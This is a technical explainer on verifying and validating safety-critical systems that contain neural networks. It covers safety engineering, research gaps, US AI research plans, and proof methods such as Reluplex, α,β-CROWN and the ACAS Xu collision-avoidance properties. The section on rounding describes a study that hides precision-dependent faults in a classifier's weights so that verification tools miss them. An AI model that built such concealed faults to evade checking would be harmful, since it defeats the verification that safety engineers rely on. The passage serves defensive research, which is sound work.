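# Verification and validation of safety-critical systems with learned components: theory, experiments and testbeds

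## What verification and validation mean for a learned component

Engineers use verification and validation to establish that a system is fit for use. Verification means showing that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the intended use in the real world. Both matter most in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Programmers used to write all the software in these systems by hand, but many systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. This component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights on examples until the function's outputs match the desired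 ones.

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as the question "Are we building the right product?" Suppose a hospital lift's doors are required to close eight seconds after they open, and they do. The lift passes verification, but it fails validation because porters need twenty seconds to wheel a bed in. Further checks against the eight-second requirement will not reveal this problem.

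Not everyone uses the words this way. An IEEE glossary of software terms defines validation as the check that software satisfies its specified requirements, which is Boehm's verification, and defines verification more narrowly as the check that each phase of development met the conditions set at its start. People who build simulators verify a simulator against their own description of it and validate it against the real world. Machine-learning researchers use "validation set" to mean examples that they hold back to choose between versions of a model, and these have no particular connection with the intended use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives definitions that agree with Boehm's but later describes verification as "validating that the system meets specified requirements". Because usage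 varies, it helps to check what was compared with what when a document calls a network "validated".

### Safety engineering for hand-written software

The conventional process starts from possible harm and works towards code. The National Academies divide it into eight steps. For an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, engineers list the hazards, such as delivering too much of the drug, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They choose a mitigation, such as an automatic stop, and turn it into a safety requirement: the pump shall stop within two seconds when the measured flow exceeds the prescribed flow by 10 percent. Then they design and build the pump, verify and validate it, monitor and maintain it in service, and document all of this for certification.

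The two-second rule is a specification, a requirement precise enough to check mathematically or by testing. Engineers give it an identifying number and link that number to the part of the design, the lines of code and the tests that deal with it. They can then trace from requirements to code to find missing functions, and from code back to requirements to find functions that nobody requested or analysed.

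A program can pass every test and still fail in cases the testers forgot, so engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the program that the tests have exercised. The weakest measure counts the statements that ran. A stronger one counts whether the tests took each branch in both directions. For the most critical flight software, aviation authorities expect a still stronger measure, modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the pump stops if the flow is too high and the pump is not flushing its tube. For each of those two conditions, the testers must produce a pair of runs in which only that condition changes and the decision changes with it. A decision with *n* conditions then needs about *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. Measuring coverage identifies code that no test has run, though even full coverage does not prove a program correct. Finding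 untested code is informative because programmers wrote each branch to satisfy requirements.

Regulators and standards bodies also set target failure rates. For a failure that would bring down an airliner, the customary target is less than one in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety equipment, has four levels, and the strictest limits equipment in continuous use to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers can reach such rates in hardware by duplicating it. If each of two independent channels has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation doesn't apply to two copies of a program, because software faults are design mistakes and both copies share them. For software, engineers therefore rely mostly on the development process, using reviewed requirements, tracing and coverage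 in place of a measured failure rate, but a learned component undermines all three.

### What stops working

No one has written down what a pedestrian looks like in terms a programmer could implement, so a network that must find pedestrians in camera images learns from examples. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of images, and training adjusts the network's weights until its boxes match theirs. Engineers can still state a top-level requirement, such as finding 99.9 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. Below that level, according to the National Academies, the component's specification is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the network's response to an input between two training examples should lie between the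 two correct responses.

The data can also be wrong in ways that no reviewer of a requirements document would catch. Annotators sometimes fail to draw boxes around objects. Rare cases barely affect an average error rate, so training tends to favor common cases at their expense. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

Requirements also can't be traced to code in a neural network as they can in conventional software, where an engineer can point to the line that stops a pump. A network's code is a short routine that multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, and it can be the same routine whether the network finds pedestrians or tumours. The network's behaviour is determined by its weights, but a single weight can contribute to many different outputs, and no weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Retraining may also change all the weights.

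Code coverage becomes nearly meaningless for the same reason, since one image can run every line of that routine. Testers could instead count the on-off patterns of the network's units. In a common kind of network, each unit outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so it has two states, somewhat like a branch in code. Three hundred units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰. Real inputs can produce only some of these, but usually still too many to test. An untested pattern also does not suggest a forgotten requirement, because nobody designed the patterns to meet requirements.

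Small changes to an input can also alter the output. Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing pixels and by putting stickers on physical objects. RobustBench, a public benchmark for such attacks, measures robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has modified them within a fixed limit. The National Academies put the best results at not much more than 70 percent. Hand-written software also has abrupt thresholds, but a programmer wrote them and can list them.

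Engineers design a system for an operational domain, the conditions (places, weather, traffic, users) in which it is meant to work. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers trained or tested a component on and the data it receives in use. It arises when training covered part of the domain poorly, when the training data came from a simulator, or when the mix of cases changes, as when a hospital with many rural patients installs an imaging system that its developers trained at a university hospital. A change in the mix can raise the error rate without any new type of input. Suppose a network errs on 0.1 percent of images in ordinary daylight and on 5 percent in low sun. If low sun makes up 1 percent of driving, the overall error rate is about 0.15 percent. In a place where low sun makes up 20 percent, the same network errs on 1.08 percent of images, about seven times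 as many.

A detector can flag when the system has left its domain, but if it depends on a learned vision component, it inherits that component's errors. Detecting novelty is even harder, because a network learns to represent the features its training task required and can fail to distinguish an object that is new in some other respect from familiar ones. A novelty detector therefore depends on the assumption that the training data varied in every way that matters, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment.

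Ordinary software can also have wrong requirements, more states than anyone can test, and a world that changes around it, so the difference with learned components is partly one of degree. But the conventional process produces a chain of documents that a sceptical outsider can read link by link, and for a learned component the middle of that chain is missing. Engineers can compensate elsewhere in the system. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down until it can. Some errors can be contained by a run-time monitor, a simpler component that watches the system in operation and hands over to a safe fallback when a condition fails. These measures reduce how much the network has to be trusted, but someone still has to show that they work.

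### Two networks at opposite ends

The problem's severity depends heavily on the network's inputs. Two aircraft examples recur in the research literature, one near each end of the range of severity.

One is a collision-avoidance network with five numeric inputs: the distance *r* to another aircraft, its bearing *θ*, its heading *ψ* relative to one's own, and the two speeds. Its output is advice, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". An engineer can write a requirement for it as inequalities. For example, the output must not be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and approaching head-on, which could be defined as *r* ≤ 1,000 metres, |*θ*| ≤ 5° and |*ψ* − 180°| ≤ 5°, at any speeds within the flight range. The training data are then no longer the only specification, and a proof tool can in principle check all of the infinitely many inputs that satisfy the inequalities. Whether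 1,000 metres is the right distance is still a question for validation.

The other is a network that takes a camera image and estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, so that a controller can steer it back. The natural requirement is that the estimate be accurate to within, say, half a metre for all images of a taxiway. Nobody can define that set, because it includes images with wet tarmac, faded paint, glare or a van in the wrong place, and no formula over pixel values separates these from pictures of something else. Engineers can define a smaller set, such as every image whose pixels differ by at most 1 percent from a given photograph, but rain can change pixels by more than that.

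### The research agenda of the National Academies

The National Academies judge that today's learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The ten research gaps they list amount to a plan for repairing verification and validation, beginning with the data. If examples are the specification, engineers need tools for specifying how many examples are needed and along which dimensions they should vary. One approach is to divide the operational domain into scenarios, which are described test situations with parameters that can vary, and set an accuracy target for each. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, can then be used to estimate how much data the target requires. The verification team should write its own data requirements, separately from the training team. The approach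 runs into a paradox with novel inputs, because engineers who manage to collect them will usually want to train on them, after which they are no longer novel.

Few public data sets exist for safety-critical tasks. The National Academies want benchmarks (fixed, public sets of tasks with rules for scoring) that record how severe a failure would be in each scenario. In symbols, if scenario *s* occurs with probability *p*(*s*), the component fails in it with probability *e*(*s*) and the failure does harm *h*(*s*), the goal is

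Σ *p*(*s*) · *e*(*s*) · *h*(*s*) ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerable risk. The condition must hold for every plausible distribution *p*, so that a component cannot pass merely because low sun was rare in the test data. This calls for learning algorithms that withstand changes of distribution, which is another of the gaps, and the known danger is that a component robust to everything becomes too cautious to be useful.

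Two of the gaps concern uncertainty. A component's confidence is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it gives with probability 0.99 are correct 99 percent of the time. Engineers can calibrate a simple classifier with a small correction and little extra data, as long as those data resemble the inputs it will receive in use. There is no general method for representing or calibrating uncertainty in the outputs that matter in practice, such as the future paths of every cyclist and pedestrian around a car. Two further gaps are that networks learn accidental correlations, such as the one between the bear and the snow, and that explanation methods still require too much manual labour to expose them.

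According to the National Academies, methods for proving properties of neural networks work at scales orders of magnitude below those of current perception networks. Competitions test verification tools on small image collections. A precise analysis repeatedly splits the problem into cases, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of successive splits. Another limitation is that most proofs about image networks concern small pixel changes, while a change in the weather often has no simple description in pixels.

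The last two gaps, on whole-system evaluation and on metrics, involve a distinction that much of the machine-learning literature overlooks. Learner-centric evaluation assesses the model that a learning algorithm produces, usually by its accuracy on held-out data, while application-centric evaluation assesses the integrated system in the environment where people will use it. The two can give very different results. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of video frames. If the misses are scattered, the tracking software compensates for them, but if they all fall within the same two seconds, the car may hit someone. The detector's score is the same in both cases. The National Academies describe application-centric methods as largely undeveloped and say they should measure three properties: reliability under expected conditions, robustness under slightly abnormal ones, and resilience,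 the ability to perform or recover under conditions that nobody predicted. Research has concentrated on the reliability of learners and has hardly touched resilience. Safety metrics also have to refer to particular scenarios and tasks, so a general-purpose accuracy figure is inadequate.

### Ten years of national plans

US government planners had been asking for much of this since 2016. The first national plan for AI research, available from the federal programme for networking and information technology research (NITRD), has one paragraph on verification and validation. It defines the terms much as Boehm did and calls for new methods because designers will not have considered every condition that a long-running autonomous system encounters. The plan discusses testbeds at more length. A testbed is a shared simulator, vehicle, facility or site where different groups can test under the same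 conditions. The planners hoped that federal agencies would open secure testbeds to outside researchers, because the agencies hold operational data that they cannot release. The plan's model for shared testing is the set of standard methods that the National Institute of Standards and Technology developed for comparing emergency-response robots.

The 2019 update, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan*, reprints that paragraph and adds a more demanding account of what theory should deliver. It says that safety engineering practices would help, but that new techniques for program analysis, testing and formal verification would also be needed to establish that a system does what it is supposed to do "and no more". The update also acknowledges that technical solutions to attacks such as adversarial inputs and corrupted training data remained elusive.

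The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) asks what level of testing is sufficient before deploying a system that is non-deterministic or not fully explainable. The Council wanted formal methods for safety-critical algorithms, ways to verify subsystems separately and then evaluate the ensemble, and new testbeds and prototyping facilities to support the work. It also anticipated the learner-application distinction, noting that for an AI system that helps to maintain equipment, repair times and availability are more informative than the accuracy of its predictions. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) announced another strategic plan, whose priorities, AIP (the American Institute of Physics) reported, would include "theoretical, computational, and experimental research". According to the Wilson Center's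 *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, the National Science Foundation has meanwhile funded testbeds in transportation, agriculture, disaster response and other fields.

### Which evidence answers which question

Only mathematical proof can establish that a property holds for every input in a stated set. A proof tool takes a network and a specification and tries to return either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that violates the specification. The tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Some tools handle a closed loop, in which a controller and the physical system it steers affect each other over time. They compute the reachable set, or a set that contains it. The reachable set is all the states the system can reach from a given set of starting states.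 When a system is too large to analyse whole, engineers divide it with contracts, each of which states that a component guarantees one thing provided its surroundings guarantee another. A proof applies to a model and a written specification, and does not show that either one matches the world.

Testers estimate how often a system fails by sampling situations from its operational profile, the probability distribution of situations in real use. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the profile. Designed experiments are better for finding where and under what circumstances the system fails. In these experiments, engineers vary conditions such as speed, distance or lighting, first in simulation and then on a test site. Because they choose hard cases on purpose, the raw share of failures does not estimate how often the system would fail in real use.

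Benchmarks show which of several methods performs best on the same tasks, and whether a field is improving. Service records show what happened when real users used a particular version of a system, but only after those users had borne the risk. An accident investigation covers a single event, but in enough depth to reveal which assumption failed, even if no one had thought to test it. Engineers combine this evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

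## Proofs about a neural network on its own

The simplest subject for a proof is a network by itself, without the sensors that feed it or the machine it steers. The problem has three parts: a network *f*, which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, a set *X* of inputs, and a condition *P* on the outputs. A proof tool has to show that

*f*(*x*) satisfies *P* for every *x* in *X*

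or return a counterexample. Usually *X* and *P* consist of linear inequalities, like those for the head-on encounter in the previous section. Most tools search for a violation and report the property as proven once they have established that none exists. Their output takes some getting used to, because "SAT" (for satisfiable) means that the tool found a violation, and "UNSAT" means that the property holds.

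### Why each unit doubles the cases

Most of this research concerns networks of the two-state units mentioned earlier, which are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. For a weighted sum *z*, the output is

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A unit is active if *z* is positive and inactive otherwise. In either state its output is a linear function of *z*, so once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. Checking a linear function against linear inequalities is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. But the states depend on the input, so covering every input can require a separate linear program for each combination of states, up to 2ⁿ for *n* units.

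Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no method is likely to escape this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody has found a method of solving one that is always quick, and a quick method for one such problem would give a quick method for all of them. The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three true-or-false variables, some of them negated, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one of the three true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

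1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

A clause is 0 if all three of its values are 0, and 1 otherwise. The negation of *q* is 1 − *q*. The last layer adds up the clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can equal the number of clauses. A tool that could always decide quickly whether it can would solve every such puzzle quickly.

Sälzer and Lange found gaps in this proof and closed them in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). One gap is that the proof needs each input to be exactly 0 or 1 but doesn't rule out the real numbers in between. Katz and colleagues try to exclude them by adding a gadget, ReLU(ε − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1 + ε) with a small ε, and requiring its value to lie between 0 and ε. But *x* = 0.5 meets this requirement, because the gadget gives 0 there. Requiring exactly ε works, since only *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 produce it. Sälzer and Lange also showed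 that the problem stays this hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, because a tool can then check every case.

These results are about the worst case. Real networks can be much easier to verify, and practical tools try to avoid checking most of the cases.

### A proof by hand

The two-unit network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) computes |*x*|. For *x* between −1 and 1, *y* is therefore at most 1, so the claim that *y* ≤ 1.5 is true, but a tool has to establish this from the weights.

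Of these methods, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but does not prove the claim, because the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

A better method bounds each unit by a straight line. For a ReLU whose input ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the line through (*l*, 0) and (*u*, *u*) lies on or above the function:

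ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, this gives ReLU(*x*) ≤ 0.5*x* + 0.5 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ −0.5*x* + 0.5. Adding the two inequalities cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1, which proves the claim.

Splitting at *x* = 0 also proves that *y* ≤ 1. For *x* ≥ 0, the second unit is inactive and *y* = *x* ≤ 1. For *x* ≤ 0, the first unit is inactive and *y* = −*x* ≤ 1.

Suppose the claim had instead been *y* ≤ 0.9, which is false. Neither type of bound could settle it, so a tool that computes only bounds would return "unknown". Splitting finds the counterexample *x* = 1. Bounds alone are therefore sound but incomplete. Splitting can be both sound and complete, because no approximation is needed once every unit's state is fixed.

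### Constraint solving and integer programming

Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that combines logical case analysis with a procedure for a particular kind of mathematics. In Reluplex, that procedure is the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

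Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on the two-unit network above, asking whether an *x* between 0 and 1 can give a *y* between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, which is too small for *y*, so the solver raises *y* to 0.5. The units' outputs must add up to *y*, so the first unit's output also rises to 0.5. A ReLU with input 0 cannot output 0.5, so the solver raises that unit's input to 0.5, and *x* with it. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0. All the constraints now hold, and the solver has found *x* = 0.5 without splitting into cases.

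On larger problems, Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible ranges of other units, and Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 percent of the units, each remaining unit was fixed in a single state. They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Two SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

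Mixed-integer programming gives the case analysis to an optimiser such as Gurobi. For a unit with input *z* between *l* and *u* and output *y*, engineers add a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

*y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≥ *z*,  *y* ≤ *u*·*b*,  *y* ≤ *z* − *l*·(1 − *b*)

Setting *b* = 1 forces *y* = *z*, and setting *b* = 0 forces *y* = 0. If *b* can take fractional values, the inequalities describe the triangle between the ReLU and the slanted line from the hand proof. The optimiser starts from this triangle and splits on *b* where the triangle is too loose. Narrower ranges for *z* make the triangles thinner, so a good bounding method speeds up the search. In exact arithmetic, both SMT solving and mixed-integer programming are sound and complete.

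### Pushing sets and lines through the network

Abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of ordinary programs, sends a whole set of inputs through the network at once. The true shape of the set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the tool encloses it in a simpler shape after each layer. Boxes give interval arithmetic. Zonotopes are tighter because they record which quantities vary together. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. In the hand example *x* = *e*₁, and each ReLU output stays within 0.25 of a sloping line:

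ReLU(*x*) = 0.25 + 0.5*e*₁ + 0.25*e*₂

ReLU(−*x*) = 0.25 − 0.5*e*₁ + 0.25*e*₃

In the sum, *e*₁ cancels and leaves 0.5 + 0.25*e*₂ + 0.25*e*₃, which lies between 0 and 1. Another shape, the star set, adds linear inequalities on the unknowns. A tool that uses star sets can split a set in two where a ReLU bends and represent both pieces exactly. This makes the method complete, but it produces many pieces.

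Linear bound propagation, of which CROWN is the best-known version, generalises the straight-line proof. It works backwards from the output that the property concerns. To get an upper bound, the tool replaces each unit whose coefficient is positive with a line above it, and each unit whose coefficient is negative with a line below it. The result is a linear expression in the previous layer. The tool repeats this step until only the network's inputs remain, then finds the expression's largest value over *X*. All of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do fast.

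Each lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, since ReLU(*z*) ≥ α*z* for all such α, but the choice affects the bound. Suppose the claim is that *y* ≥ −0.5. With slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second, the bound is *y* ≥ *x*, which doesn't prove the claim because *x* can be as low as −1. Equal slopes give *y* ≥ 0, which is enough to prove it. The tool α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps that raise the bound, as its developers explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Even with the best slopes, the bound can be lower than the true minimum, so the method remains incomplete.

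### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into parts. The tool first bounds the whole problem. If that does not prove the property, it either cuts *X* in two or picks an unstable unit, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative over *X*, and treats its two states separately. It bounds each part, discards those where the property holds, and splits the rest. It stops when no parts are left or when it finds a counterexample. The search tree can grow exponentially, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how tools recompute tighter bounds after each split to slow this growth.

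*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that splitting on a unit does not automatically improve a linear bound, because the propagation treats each unit separately. In the hand example, the first unit outputs exactly *x* on the branch *x* ≥ 0. If the lower line for the second unit is 0, the lower bound for *y* is *x*. Its minimum over the original range of inputs is still −1, because the calculation has not used the condition *x* ≥ 0. The tool β-CROWN subtracts a term β*x* with β ≥ 0. On this branch β*x* is never negative, so *x* − β*x* is still a valid lower bound, and β = 1 raises its minimum to 0. Here the tool could have shortened the range of *x* instead. For a unit deep inside a network, however, the condition involves many inputs at once, and the extra term, whose coefficient β is a Lagrange multiplier, uses that condition with little computation.

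The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, optimises the slopes and the multipliers together and processes many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. It also tightens the bounds with cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several units. For small networks it can switch to mixed-integer programming. Like the constraint solvers, it is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, though it may run out of time.

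No tool is best on every network. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested eight complete verification tools on 79 networks that classify small images, without tuning the tools. Of 2,500 verification problems on ReLU networks for handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five CPU-based tools, but only 42 were solved by all five. Someone with a difficult network should probably try several tools.

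### Training networks that are easier to verify

The number of unstable units depends on the network's weights, so engineers can train a network in a way that makes proofs easier. One method computes interval bounds around each training example and adjusts the weights until even the worst outputs within those bounds give the right answer. Networks trained this way tend to have fewer unstable units, and bounds that take little computation are often enough to prove properties of them. They also tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, so developers often combine this training objective with others. According to Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team gave the interval-bound objective a weight of 0.01 when training one of its test networks.

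Another approach bounds how sensitive the network is to changes in its input. A Lipschitz constant of *L* means that moving the input by a distance ε changes the output by at most *L*·ε. Suppose a classifier's top score leads the runner-up by 2, and this lead has *L* = 5. An input change of size 0.3 can shrink the lead by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so it cannot change the answer. This check takes milliseconds, but it underestimates robustness and is useful mainly for networks trained to keep *L* small.

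### The ACAS Xu networks

The collision-avoidance network with five inputs in the previous section comes from ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the limited memory of certified flight hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested points.

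Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, with the distance *r* in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input set is

1,500 ≤ *r* ≤ 1,800,  −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06,  *ψ* ≥ 3.10,  *v*own ≥ 980,  *v*int ≥ 960

and the output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The table gives the results for all ten, with times converted to hours.

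| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 |
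| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof | 27.7 |
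| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 5.5 |

About ten days of computing produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, since the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

The 35 counterexamples to property 2, by contrast, arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. After a turn advisory, they can therefore rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is distant. On reflection, this behaviour was judged acceptable. The tool had correctly found violations, but the requirement was wrong, and whether a requirement is right is a question of validation that a proof cannot settle.

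The networks are still a standard test for proof tools. The 2026 competition included 186 queries about them, with a six-hour limit for the whole set.

### What the proof covers

The inequalities of property 3 describe a much smaller set of situations than its wording does. Angles run from −π to π, and an exactly head-on intruder has *ψ* = π or −π, which are the same heading. The condition *ψ* ≥ 3.10 therefore covers headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side of head-on. An intruder equally far to the other side has *ψ* ≤ −3.10 and falls outside the set, as does an intruder at 1,400 feet. The proof does not cover these two cases, although the networks may well behave correctly in both.

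The property also applies very late, because the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and from 1,800 feet would meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet. The property does not specify which way to turn, either. Whether following the advice from further out prevents a collision depends on the closed loop, which needs a different kind of proof.

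Specifications for image networks are usually weaker still. The most common one is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every image within a distance ε of a particular image. The label doesn't have to be correct, so a network that labels every image "clear road" is robust but would be lethal in a car. Proving local robustness around 10,000 test images also proves nothing about images farther than ε from all of them. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a global version, which covers all inputs, by comparing two copies of the network, but this doubles the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks.

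Local robustness is a poor substitute for a safety requirement, but engineers can specify it even when they cannot define a pedestrian, and a failure shows how small a change in the input can alter the output. Engineers can write better properties when the inputs are measurements. For example, some networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Some of the properties to be checked for these networks require the estimate to fall within an expected range for given ranges of sensor readings, so they at least partly define what a correct estimate is.

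### Rounding

The mathematics so far uses real numbers, but computers round their results. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. Different hardware and software libraries add a network's terms in different orders, so the same weights can give different outputs on two machines, and sometimes in two runs on the same machine.

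Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added a unit to a digit classifier that computes a sum like the one above and, depending on the result, switches on a hidden fault. One such network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. They ran ten configurations of well-known proof tools, including β-CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, on networks with such faults. All ten failed to detect the fault that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition. The latter fault, however, never appeared in the eight environments they tried. They also proved that bounds computed by standard methods can fail to contain a deployed network's output if the order of addition can vary.

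An attacker designed those weights, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a much smaller risk for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray took a sensitivity check of the kind described above, which other researchers had formally proven correct for real numbers, and searched for images that refuted its certificates. On three normally trained networks, the search found none at the usual values of ε. It found false certificates only for changes of around a millionth or less.

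He then tampered with the weights, adding a constant of a million or more to the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic small values lose precision when added to such large ones. The search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates (0.25 percent) for digits and 7.9 percent of those for small colour photographs. Rounding therefore looks like a minor problem for a network with comfortable margins from a trusted source, but a serious one when the weights come from an untrusted source.

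Murray's fix requires the top score to beat the others by a larger margin, *L*·ε plus an allowance for the most that rounding could shift the outputs for any input within distance ε. The new check rejected every certificate he had refuted and still took milliseconds per image. It rejected few valid certificates except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of those lost. He proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the tool that runs the check is separate Python code that has not been proved correct. The method works only for simple layered networks and requires rounding to follow the usual standard.

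A more general solution would probably take a lot of computation, since Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard. They expect that practical tools will need a deployment with a known, fixed order. Another option is to analyse the code that runs on the device. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows why this is useful, using a standard activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. Earlier attempts to apply software verifiers to network code had mixed results.

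### Checking the proof separately

The proof tool can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues said that their safeguards did not guarantee soundness. König notes that leading tools sometimes give different answers to the same question. Anyone can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to catch because it may rest on hundreds of thousands of cases.

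Proving the tool correct would show that its results can be trusted, but these tools are large and heavily optimised, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes such a proof as close to infeasible. Instead, the tool can produce a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues for this approach and describes how Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produces these certificates.

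The hand example shows what a certificate contains. To prove *y* ≤ 1.5 by splitting, the tool must show that *y* ≥ 1.5 is impossible in each branch. In the branch *x* ≥ 0 the constraints include

*x* ≤ 1,  *y* − *x* ≤ 0,  −*y* ≤ −1.5

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, a contradiction. The list of multipliers, here 1, 1 and 1, is called a Farkas certificate for this branch. The other branch has its own certificate. The checker confirms that the two branches cover every case, then multiplies and adds the inequalities in exact fractions and checks that the result is a contradiction. A certificate that passes is valid regardless of how the tool found the multipliers or what rounding errors it made. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time for each check grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and the numbers in them.

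The obstacle is the number of branches in the search. A proof for property 1 of ACAS Xu would draw on a search with 1.5 million splits across the networks. Tools also store many intermediate results that are not part of the final proof, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) splits the proof into two parts. One shows that a smaller, approximate network has the property, and the other shows that the approximation covers everything the original network can do. This approach was still work in progress in 2025.

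The checker must also be trustworthy, and researchers have built one with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. But the inequalities in these certificates describe a network that computes with real numbers, so a correct certificate does not rule out the hidden faults that Szász and colleagues built. An engineer who wants a guarantee for the deployed network also needs to analyze rounding errors.

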